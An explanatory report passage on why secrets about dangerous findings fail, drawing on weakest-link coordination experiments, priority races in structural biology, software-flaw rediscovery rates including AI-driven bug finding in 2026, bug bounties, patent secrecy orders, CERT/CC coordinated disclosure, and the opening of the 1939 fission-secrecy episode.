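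1. A single holder with $p$ above $h$ will end the secret, however restrained the others are, unless somebody pays that holder or prevents it from publishing.
2. Secrets will last longer when there are few holders and rediscovery is slow. If rediscovery speeds up, they will become shorter even when the original holders are as careful as before.
3. When holders doubt one another, promises and agreed dates will preserve a secret only if they reach every holder. One holder who has heard nothing can be enough to end it.
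4. Money and deferred credit will make the most difference to holders with the least to lose from disclosure. Holders with a large $h$ will mostly stay silent without a reward, provided that they trust the others.

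## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link games

In theory, holders who would all gain from silence may fail to stay silent because they doubt one another. Economists have studied this kind of doubt in laboratory games since the 1980s. The players, mostly students, each choose a number, and the lowest number in the group largely determines what everyone earns.

### Two early results

Jack Hirshleifer, who had introduced the sum, minimum and maximum rules, tested all three with Glenn Harrison in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987). They expected people to free-ride least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When players chose simultaneously, they got only partway to the outcome the theory considers ideal.

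A few years later, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published a much gloomier result, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a minimum-effort game. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. A player who chose $e_i$ earned, in dollars,

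$$0.20\,\min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 0.10\,e_i + 0.60$$

Some of the possible earnings were:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone does best if they all choose 7. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only 10 cents, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents.

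A unit of effort costs 10 cents, which corresponds to a holder's reward for publishing, $p$. It brings in 20 cents if everybody matches it, which corresponds to the holder's share of the harm, $h$. If the other players will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will choose 7. In a group of 15, this means being about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

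The players were much less certain, and their first choices varied widely. By the tenth round, 72% of them had gone down to 1, the most common choice in every group.

They had not misunderstood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of the players chose 7 straight away, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84% were down to 1 within five rounds. (Even 96% would often be too few for a secret. If each of 15 players independently chooses 7 with that probability, all of them do so only 54% of the time.)

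Some of the students then played the original game in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the players reached 7 within seven rounds, although they had just seen their large group fail twice. When the players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

This pattern is roughly what the potential function predicts. It favours high effort only if $h > np$, and for pairs with these payoffs both sides equal 20 cents. The payoffs therefore don't push players who keep changing partners strongly towards either high or low effort. A player with a permanent partner can also choose 7 for a round or two to show the partner what to do, which costs at most 60 cents a round.

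The two studies are compatible despite their apparent contradiction. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) report in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* that both found substantial success only in groups of two. Harrison and Hirshleifer's clearest results also came from players who moved in turn, which removes much of the doubt about what others will do. Low effort in Van Huyck's large groups was not free-riding, because a player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents whether the others choose 1 or 7. The minimum rule removes most of the temptation to free-ride but leaves players unsure whether others will contribute.

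### Larger groups and more expensive effort

The effect of group size depends on the payment rule. In another set of experiments, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the group's median effort, with a penalty for choosing a number far from it. With three minor exceptions, these groups settled within ten rounds on the first round's median. One low choice hardly moves a median, so the others had no reason to lower their own.

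Crawford explains the difference by supposing that players adjust to what they have seen others do. In a simplified game with two levels of effort, people who meet in random pairs do better with high effort as long as more than half the population chooses it. High effort can therefore persist even if a few players choose low effort. If the whole population plays as one group, a single low choice makes low effort better for everyone else.

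Riedl and colleagues repeated the minimum-effort game for 30 rounds at Maastricht University, with the same payoffs converted into points. Players could see everyone's past choices. In groups of eight, 64% of players chose 7 in the first round. Three of the eight groups reached 7 and held it for much of the second half of the experiment, and another kept its lowest effort at 3 towards the end. In the other four, effort fell towards 1.

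In all three groups of 24, the lowest effort was 1 in every round. Only five of the 72 players chose 1 in the first round, but each group had at least one of them. By the 13th round, at least 90% of the players were choosing 1 or 2.

Goeree and Holt found that the cost of effort matters as well as group size. Riedl and colleagues add that even pairs may fail to coordinate if effort is expensive enough or partners keep changing.

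Some groups coordinate better than their size would suggest. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Danish players often coordinated well in groups of up to six, with mixed results in groups of nine. In another experiment, groups of five small teams, with each team acting as one player, did better than groups of five individuals. This result is mildly encouraging for withholding dangerous findings, which are also usually held by teams.

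### When nobody knows how much is enough

A secret may only need to last until a repair is ready, but those keeping it may not know when that will be. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested similar uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, with 580 students in Vienna in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens. Under the minimum rule, every member of a group lost €15 unless each of the ten contributed at least a threshold number of tokens. Some groups knew the threshold was 15, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach either 150 or an unknown number from 100 to 200, so one member could make up for another's shortfall.

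A player's first ten tokens cost 10 cents each and the rest 50 cents each, and every token paid each group member 5 cents. Contributing 15 tokens instead of none therefore cost a player a net €2.75, to help avoid a loss of €15.

The students played once without communicating. They then joined new groups, in which each member made a non-binding pledge to contribute a certain amount and suggested a total for the group. Everyone could read the pledges before choosing how much to contribute. The students did not learn the results of the first round until the end, so a group could not learn from a failure and try again. This makes the experiment closer to keeping a secret than the repeated games are.

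The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Under the minimum rule, uncertainty about the threshold made groups fail far more often, although average contributions hardly changed. With a known threshold and pledges, 99 of the 100 players contributed at least 15 tokens. The remaining player contributed 10, and that player's group was the only one of the ten to fail. With an uncertain threshold, 5% of players contributed nothing, and 40% of groups had at least one member who contributed too little to meet any possible threshold. Even a narrow threshold range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the chance of success to 46%.

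Under the minimum rule, it is an equilibrium for all ten players to contribute the same number of tokens, whatever that number is within the uncertain range. This includes 20, which would have guaranteed success, so the equilibria alone do not predict the failure. Players failed because they had to guess which number the others would choose, and some apparently gave up.

Under the sum rule, the difference between 60% and 50% was not statistically significant, and the chance of success was 74% when the range of uncertainty was narrow. This part of the evidence is less settled, because in an earlier experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty under the sum rule cut the success rate from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think the results may differ because their own players mostly kept their pledges, or because the earlier players saw how others behaved in practice rounds.

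The result suggests that holders of a dangerous finding would do better to agree to stay silent until a particular date than until disclosure is safe. The date could turn out to be too early, and if the holders expect somebody to extend it, they will again have to guess how long the others will wait.

### Paying groups to recover

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, which a journal published in 2006, asked how a group can recover once coordination has failed. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into about 60 "firms" of four, which stayed together for 30 rounds. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and earned

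$$200 - 5E_i + B\,\min(E_1, \dots, E_4)$$

where $E_i$ is the employee's own hours and $B$ is a bonus rate. The amounts are in an experimental currency worth 500 to the dollar or the euro.

For the first ten rounds, the bonus was 6, so an hour of hard work cost 5 and earned at most 6. The lowest effort was zero in 71% of cases. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms and left it at 6 in the rest.

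To gain on average by going from 0 to 10 hours alone, an employee at a bonus of 6 has to be about 94% sure that each colleague will do the same. The figure falls to 85% at a bonus of 8 and 71% at a bonus of 14. (Brandts and Cooper's working paper gives 76% for the highest bonus, but that is the figure for a bonus of 11.)

Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large raises unexpectedly worked no better than small ones. Pausing the game and announcing the same bonus again did not improve it. In some firms the experimenters later cut the bonus to 10 or even back to 6, with little effect on effort. Raising the bonus after 20 rounds instead of ten still helped, but less.

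Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to increase effort at the same time. Nearly all employees worked harder after a raise of any size, and if enough of them increased their effort by a large amount, the others generally followed. Theories based on noise and learning did not predict this. With four employees and a cost of 5, the condition $h > np$ requires a bonus above 20, so it wrongly predicts that even a bonus of 14 would fail.

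The signal worked partly because employees could see each colleague's effort. In related experiments, Brandts and Cooper found that firms whose employees saw only the lowest effort were much less likely to recover. A holder that stays silent is in an even worse position, because the others may not know it has anything to withhold.

If the same thing holds for secrets, a small payment announced to all the holders could reassure them as effectively as a large one. This would apply only to holders who prefer silence as long as the others stay silent. In every version of the game, the bonus for an hour of work exceeded its cost, so nobody could gain by being the only one to slack. The results therefore don't show what it would take to keep a holder silent if that holder would rather publish.

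### Messages, advice and binding promises

In a second set of experiments, published in 2007 as *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper let a manager send messages to the employees as well as change their bonus. Messages were more effective than bonus changes at rescuing a failing firm. The best messages asked directly for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and suggested that the employees were well paid.

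Carlsson and colleagues' experiment had no manager, but pledges tripled the success rate under the minimum rule when the threshold was known. Players often pledged more than they had contributed in the first round, and were more likely to keep a pledge if others had made similar ones. They had little reason to lie, because if the other nine contribute 15 tokens, a player who pledges 15 and contributes nothing saves €2.75 but loses €15.

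That makes the pledges more believable than the vague messages in Barbieri and Malueg's model, where players know their own costs but not each other's. In the Vienna experiment, everybody had the same costs and pledged an exact number. Two AI labs that keep their research schedules and finances secret are more like Barbieri and Malueg's players.

Messages also seem to help less as groups grow. Riedl and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that communication and leadership led to full coordination only in very small groups, with mixed results in somewhat larger ones. Carlsson and colleagues cite another experiment in which larger groups benefited less from communication. Their own success rate of 90% in groups of ten is therefore unusually high, probably in large part because the threshold was known.

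It also matters whether players know what the others have heard. Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) had groups play the minimum-effort game in "generations", with each generation leaving advice for the next. Sometimes each player received advice privately. At other times everyone received the same advice, and in one version the experimenter also read it aloud, so everyone knew that everyone else had heard it. Groups were most likely to reach high effort when the advice was read aloud.

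A trusted aggregator may therefore achieve less by reassuring holders one at a time than by telling them all together. If it telephones five teams separately and asks each to wait, each team knows that it was asked but not whether the other four were. On a joint call, every team would know that the others had been asked too.

Ala Avoyan and Joao Ramos (2023) had players announce their planned effort before the game and commit to it step by step. In theory, this makes full effort the only equilibrium. In the laboratory, players earned more this way than with several kinds of non-binding communication.

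Holders who don't trust one another enough to promise two years of silence might do better to commit gradually. They could each agree to a month, then another, and watch whether anybody broke the agreement. But a computer enforced the players' commitments in the experiment, whereas a contract between holders can punish a team that publishes but cannot make the finding secret again.

### Growing a group and excluding members

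Roberto Weber (2006) tried to avoid the problem of large groups by starting with small ones. Once a small group was coordinating well, he slowly added players who knew the group's history. According to Riedl and colleagues, groups grown this way reliably did better than the minimum with up to nine players, but they rarely reached the highest effort. About a third of the groups occasionally did so with 12 players.

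A few AI labs could likewise start an agreement to withhold dangerous findings and admit others once it had worked for a while. But they could not control how many others held a finding. Anyone who rediscovers it joins the group uninvited and may know nothing of the group's record of withholding.

Riedl and colleagues achieved much larger improvements by letting players choose their partners. In each round, every player chose an effort level and which of the others they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among the people they interacted with, and rose in proportion to the number of those people.

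When players could choose their partners, the lowest effort reached 7 within ten rounds in nine of ten groups of eight. Average group earnings over all rounds were 913 points out of a possible 1,040, compared with 630 in groups without that choice. Groups of 24 did just as well. From the ninth round until the second-last, at least 98.6% of their members chose 7, whereas nearly everyone ended up choosing 1 or 2 when they could not choose their partners.

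Players achieved this by excluding those who put in low effort. In groups of eight, players hardly ever refused to interact with someone whose effort matched or exceeded their own. They refused 38.5% of the time when the other player's effort was lower than their own and the lowest among their partners. Most excluded players then raised their effort, and the others let them back in. By the end, nearly everyone was interacting with everyone else.

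Excluding another player reduced the excluder's short-term earnings in 52% of cases, because the excluder then had fewer partners. Even so, when one player in a group of 24 repeatedly lowered their effort, some of the others eventually refused to deal with that person for good.

Exclusion works in the experiment because players are no longer exposed to the low effort of anyone they exclude. But excluding a research team doesn't stop it from publishing a dangerous finding it already has. Exclusion could protect future findings if labs stopped sharing unpublished work with a partner that had leaked, but they would have to know who had leaked. Players in Riedl and colleagues' experiment could look up every past choice of every other player, whereas labs may never learn who wrote an anonymous post.

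The threat of exclusion also weakens when the game is about to end. In the last round, between one and four members of each group of 24 dropped below 7, although they could gain nothing by it if the others stayed at 7. A researcher leaving the field, or a company about to close, may likewise have little to fear from former partners.

### Where secrets differ from the games

Laboratory groups can recover from failures to coordinate. Van Huyck's pairs reached the highest effort after their members had failed twice in a larger group, and Brandts and Cooper's firms recovered from ten rounds of low effort. Most of Riedl and colleagues' groups succeeded only after some members had made too little effort and been punished for it. Disclosing a secret can't be undone, so when a group is withholding research, only the time before the first failure matters.

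By that standard, even the best groups did badly. In the groups of 24 that could choose their partners, 65% of members chose 7 in the first round and 7% chose 1. If effort had meant withholding research, five of these 72 people would have published everything immediately, and the high effort from the ninth round onwards would have come too late to protect anything. The students in Vienna faced something closer to a single decision. Under the minimum rule and without pledges, 30% of their groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and the average chance of success was 2% when the threshold was uncertain.

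Players also know how many others are in the group and that all of them are playing. Pledges work in groups of ten because everyone makes one and can read the others. If an eleventh person who hadn't seen the pledges could ruin the outcome for the group, the other ten would have much less reason to keep theirs. People who hold a dangerous finding face the same problem whenever somebody else may have discovered it.

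The games also offer no reward for defecting first. In Van Huyck's game, a player who drops from 7 to 1 while everyone else stays at 7 sees their earnings fall from $1.30 to $0.70. If the experimenters had also paid 70 cents to anyone who was the only player to choose 1, that player would earn $1.40, and universal high effort would no longer be stable. A holder whose credit for publishing ($p$) exceeds its share of the harm ($h$) has the same incentive to defect. These experiments therefore test what happens when holders doubt each other, but not the prediction that a single holder with this incentive will end the secret.

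These experiments also cannot show how people treat harm to outsiders, because the players themselves bear the whole loss when a group fails. A researcher who worries about hospital patients might be more careful than a student who stands to lose 60 cents.

Some of the differences make the laboratory results look too pessimistic. The players in the repeated games were mostly strangers who could not talk, whereas the leading researchers on a subject often know one another and can talk directly. Researchers may also have a stronger incentive to withhold than the players had to choose high effort. In Van Huyck's game the benefit of effort was only twice its cost. If researchers thought the harm to themselves from publication was 20 times the reward for publishing, each member of a group of 15 would need to be about 81% sure that each of the others would withhold, instead of the 95% needed when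 the ratio is two.

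## Field data on priority, rediscovery and coordinated silence

Scientists compete to publish first, and people independently make the same discoveries. Publication records give some idea of what researchers gain by being first, and records of software flaws show how often someone else finds a flaw that its discoverer kept secret.

### What scientists lose by coming second

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies races in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database hides the deposit until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure while both deposits are still hidden, they must have solved it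 separately. The team whose structure becomes public first wins the race.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Losing was costly, but not disastrous:

| Outcome | Losers compared with winners |
|---|---|
| Chance of publishing the paper | 2.6% lower |
| Chance of a top-ten journal | nearly 20% lower |
| Citations to the paper | 21% fewer |
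| Chance of still depositing structures five years later | about 6% lower |
| Citations to later work | 20% fewer |

The losing paper gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the race is far from winner-take-all. Most of the gap arises because losing papers end up in less prestigious journals, and it shrinks to 4% when Hill and Stein control for the journal. The outcome was not strictly random, but prestigious and obscure teams each beat the other often enough to make it hard to predict.

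Structural biologists greatly overestimate the harm from losing a race to publish. The 822 surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27% and the resulting loss of citations at 59%. In the records, the figures were 3% and 21%. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations, compared with an actual average of about 0.6%.

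A holder who keeps most of the credit after somebody else publishes has less reason to publish first. In the notation used for deferred credit, the citations suggest that a beaten team keeps a fraction $\delta = 0.79$ of the reward, while the biologists believed it was 0.41. With $p = 1$ and $h = 2$, a holder with the biologists' beliefs needs to be about 30% sure that the others will stay silent, compared with about 11% for a holder who believes the citation-based figure. Telling researchers how much credit they would keep might therefore make them more willing to wait.

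Little-known teams lose more when they are beaten, however. A high-reputation team that beats an obscure one gets 65% of the citations, while an obscure team that beats a high-reputation one gets only 46%.

The gap between first and second place is also smaller than $p$, because a team that never publishes gets no citations. The losers in these races had already finished their work, so they could publish soon after the winners. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a competitor had published the result. A holder who waits two years may therefore keep much less than 79% of the credit. Some journals now consider such papers within a grace period, but this helps only if the period is as long as the secret needs to last.

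### Competition before publication

The desire to be first also makes scientists secretive while they are still working. In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009) asked bioscientists in Britain and Germany how willing they were to share unpublished results. Some questions were about requests from individual colleagues for data or materials, and others were about presenting to a whole conference.

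In one model of requests between colleagues, two scientists compete for a prize. Sharing helps the other scientist win, so neither shares if they will never deal with each other again. Suppose the prize is worth 10 units, each has a 50% chance of winning it, and sharing without getting anything back reduces that chance to 30%. Sharing then lowers a scientist's expected winnings by 2 units. If receiving the other's materials in future is worth half a unit each time, cooperation is stable only if both expect at least four more exchanges.

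The survey generally supported the model. Scientists were less willing to share, in either way, when they faced more competition or thought patents more important. Untenured researchers, who may not expect to stay in the field, were less willing to help individual colleagues. But these are questionnaire answers, and people may share less than they say they would.

This secrecy keeps unfinished dangerous work from spreading, but it also leaves the teams doing it unaware of one another. Two teams that hide their progress until they submit their papers have little time to agree to withhold them.

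### Two estimates of rediscovery

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data from an anonymous group that collected more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, allowing for those still secret when the study ended. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

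An average of 6.9 years before disclosure implies a constant rate of about 0.145 disclosures a year, or a 13.5% chance in any year. That rate is about four times the 0.037 that fits RAND's figure of 40% over 14 years. The lower rate is misleading because the group found many of its flaws long after 2002, so outsiders had much less than 14 years to rediscover them. The 5.76% figure is lower than 13.5% partly because it is a median across years and covers a larger set of exploits, including some whose status was unknown.

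RAND's method counts a rediscovery only if the flaw becomes public. It therefore measures $rf$, where $r$ is the rate of rediscovery and $f$ is the fraction of finders who publish, and 6.9 years is a direct estimate of $1/(rf)$. If half of the finders published, $r$ would be about 0.29 a year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two separate parties reported the same flaw to its developers. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was 3.5%, but its records are incomplete. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL credited only one.

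Much of the difference between the studies comes from who was searching. RAND compared one professional team's private stock of flaws with those the public found. The team wanted flaws it could use in attacks, so it may have looked in different places from people who report flaws to developers. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws with one another and with the developers' own staff, and many of these people use similar tools. The flaws RAND studied were also mostly in closed software such as Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects.

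The studies also followed flaws for different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only until developers released a fix, because there is little reason to report a flaw after that. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. Fixes presumably explain some of the later decline in rediscoveries, so flaws left unfixed for a year might have had more finders than the 12.7% implies. Neither study could count criminals or spies who found a flaw and told nobody.

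### Rediscovery since AI joined the search

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that by April 2026 the duplicate reports Linux's maintainers complained about were arriving within the few days it took to fix a flaw. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, told the list that Samba was getting more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws.

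These are maintainers' impressions, and not everyone shares them. A contributor to the same discussion had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called them duplicates.

Bagnall also noticed that false reports, unlike valid ones, all differed from one another. This may help explain why only 17% of the possible flaws in Echo's test of three models appeared in more than one model's results. If many of those possible flaws were false alarms, the overlap among the real ones would be higher than 17%.

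*PROBE* (2026) provides better evidence of such agreement. It compared bugs found by AI agents with a reference set found by people. Across 28 types of bug, one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna typically matched another run about six times as well as it matched the human set. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine of its runs, and a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found.

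Models tend to miss the same flaws too. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on known flaws. The three best together found about nine in ten, but all eight missed 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been independent. Newer models may soon find flaws that today's models miss, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed, and missed only four that the predecessor had found.

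Rediscovery doesn't always take the best model. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), cheap models found most of a set of real flaws that AI had already discovered, although no single search did. Repeating the search and using several different models both helped. But *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested public models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even when told which file to examine, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

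The following table applies the formula $1/(rf)$ to some of these rates. Bagnall gave no period for Samba's duplicates, so the last row assumes they arrive within 90 days.

| Evidence | $r$ per year | Average secrecy if all finders publish | Average secrecy if one in five publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 10.8% in a year | 0.11 | 8.7 years | 44 years |
| Android, 21.9% in a year | 0.25 | 4.0 years | 20 years |
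| Chrome, 6.9% in the first month | 0.86 | 1.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Android, 13.9% in the first month | 1.8 | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Samba in 2026, a third in 90 days | 1.6 | 7 months | 3.0 years |

The estimates for Chrome and Android differ about sevenfold depending on whether they use the first month or the whole year. If Samba is typical, AI may not have raised $r$ much above the highest earlier rates, but Linux's experience suggests a much larger increase. If a flaw had an even chance of rediscovery within a week, $r$ would be about 36 a year, and a secret would last seven weeks on average even if only one finder in five published.

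An average rate can also be misleading, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, that people rediscover each easy flaw four times a year on average and each hard one once every 20 years, and that every finder publishes. Easy flaws then stay secret for three months on average and hard ones for 20 years, but the average rate of about 2 a year suggests six months for both. A holder therefore needs to know whether its secret is easy or hard to rediscover. It could ask several widely available models to solve the same problem without hints, on computers it controls. If they succeed, the secret probably won't last.

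More rediscovery has not yet led to more attacks per flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* cites an analysis for the first half of 2026 in which the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

### Bug bounties

Many software companies pay a bug bounty to people who report flaws privately. They usually require finders to stay silent until the flaw is fixed, and pay only the first person to report it. Finders therefore race to tell the company instead of racing to publish. They can often publish an account afterwards, so a bounty combines a side payment with deferred credit.

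Herr and colleagues say that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's developer will, sometimes a great deal more. Finders who report flaws to developers anyway may want recognition or care about the people an attack would harm. In the model, they have a larger $h$ and need a smaller payment.

It is uncertain how much bounties change behaviour. A study of Chrome that Herr and colleagues cite found that by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of its critical flaws than Google's staff were. But companies introduced bounties while the number of people looking for flaws was growing, and Herr and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured the bounties' general effect on disclosure.

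Payments attract unwanted claimants, as the theory predicts. Herr and colleagues mention people who submit the same flaw repeatedly under different names. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in February 2026 after receiving many worthless reports. Reports kept arriving, and their quality improved. This suggests that many finders did not need the money, although better AI models probably explain much of the improvement.

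Buying a flaw doesn't guarantee that it will stay secret either. The group that Ablon and Bogart studied had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the flaws behind seven of them became public, compared with about 40% for the whole collection. The sellers may have found flaws that were easier to find, or told other people about them, but nine purchases are too few to tell which.

### Silence by government order

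If someone paying for silence needs every holder's agreement, any one holder can hold out, but a government can order people to stay silent and compensate them later. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their work or applying for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

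In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the programme seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. Those later inventions are a benefit of publication, so their value should be subtracted from the harm when calculating $H$, society's net loss from disclosure. The result is encouraging for compulsory secrecy, though the circumstances were unusually favourable. Many of the inventors must have wanted their side to win the war, and they could expect the orders to end when it did.

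The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent, and about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks one can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

The Act also lets inventors claim compensation for damage that an order causes and for the government's use of the invention. They can claim once the patent would otherwise have been ready to grant. If the inventor and the government agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. But courts have required proof of actual losses, which is hard to give when the inventor has never been allowed to sell the invention, and the Act offers little to a scientist whose main loss is recognition.

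Compulsion solves the hold-out problem only for people the government can reach. The Patent Office learns of an invention when somebody applies for a patent, so a researcher can disclose a method online before the office knows about it. Secrecy orders have also caused conflict with academic cryptographers who wanted to publish their work.

### Coordinating many companies

The nearest thing to a working trusted aggregator is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, which helps people disclose software flaws. It belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. When one flaw affects products from dozens of companies, CERT/CC generally works as follows:

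1. A finder reports the flaw privately, often after failing to get an answer from a company.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and works out which companies' products might contain the flaw.
3. It contacts those companies, shares the technical details in confidence and sets a date for publication. The default is 45 days after the first attempt to contact them.
4. Each company tests its own products and prepares a fix, while CERT/CC passes on questions and drafts a public notice.
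5. On the agreed date, the companies release their fixes and CERT/CC publishes the notice, usually crediting the finder.

CERT/CC can extend the deadline in unusual cases, or publish early if the flaw leaks or attackers start using it. Otherwise it publishes on time, even if some companies have no fix.

The deadline is necessary because the fixes are not all ready until the slowest company finishes, and a single disclosure before then ends the secret. Without a deadline, that company could keep all the others waiting while the risk of a leak grew. A fixed date also gives the companies a known target, and having one greatly improved cooperation in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment.

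But every company that CERT/CC contacts could leak the flaw. If each of 50 companies had a 2% chance of leaking it, the flaw would stay secret only 36% of the time. Contacting fewer companies reduces this risk but leaves the others' customers without a fix.

The system worked well in 2008, after the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to false websites. Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters in March to plan a response, and CERT/CC helped to coordinate the companies. On 8 July, Microsoft, Cisco and many others released fixes together. The details had stayed secret for months until then, and the fixes did not make them obvious.

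Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he presented the details at a conference on 6 August, so that people had time to install the fixes. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a largely correct guess. Knowing that a serious flaw existed had been enough for a capable outsider to work out much of it. A security company that already knew the details then posted an explanation by mistake. It quickly withdrew the post, but others had copied it, and attack code was public within days.

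In another case, the secret got out before the planned release date. In June 2017 a Google researcher told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. Other teams independently found the same flaws within months. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers had to prepare some of their changes in public, and outsiders noticed. A news site described the problem on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, before some fixes were ready. The companies hadn't told CERT/CC in advance, so it couldn't coordinate their response.

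Some finders may also distrust an aggregator with government ties. Householder (2015) notes in *Vulnerability Coordination and Concurrency* that the US Department of Defense sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, so a finder might worry that a report would help US spies before it helped the public.

AI is straining this system. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, said their processes were "bursting at the seams" even with a maximum secrecy period of 90 days. Linux's maintainers have responded by treating AI-found flaws as already public. But Bagnall points out that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a fix, so companies that share a flaw have more reason to release their fixes simultaneously. Shorter secrecy periods may address both concerns, provided companies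 can prepare fixes faster.

All of this depends on a fix, and nobody can patch a recipe for a pathogen or a training method that works on downloaded models. Such findings may have to stay secret for much longer. At the rate assumed for Samba, with one finder in five publishing, a finding has about a 96% chance of staying secret for CERT/CC's 45 days and about a 27% chance of staying secret for four years.

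## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 a few physicists tried to withhold a finding that nobody could prepare a fix for. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, and he published the result almost immediately. Physicists then wanted to know whether the splitting nucleus releases neutrons. If each fission released enough neutrons to cause more than one further fission, the resulting chain reaction might power an industry or a bomb.

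Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists found scientific secrecy an alien idea. They also thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard proposed would not work. The discovery of fission made a chain reaction seem possible, but it did not change their view of secrecy.

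### Szilard's appeal

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explains that he saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

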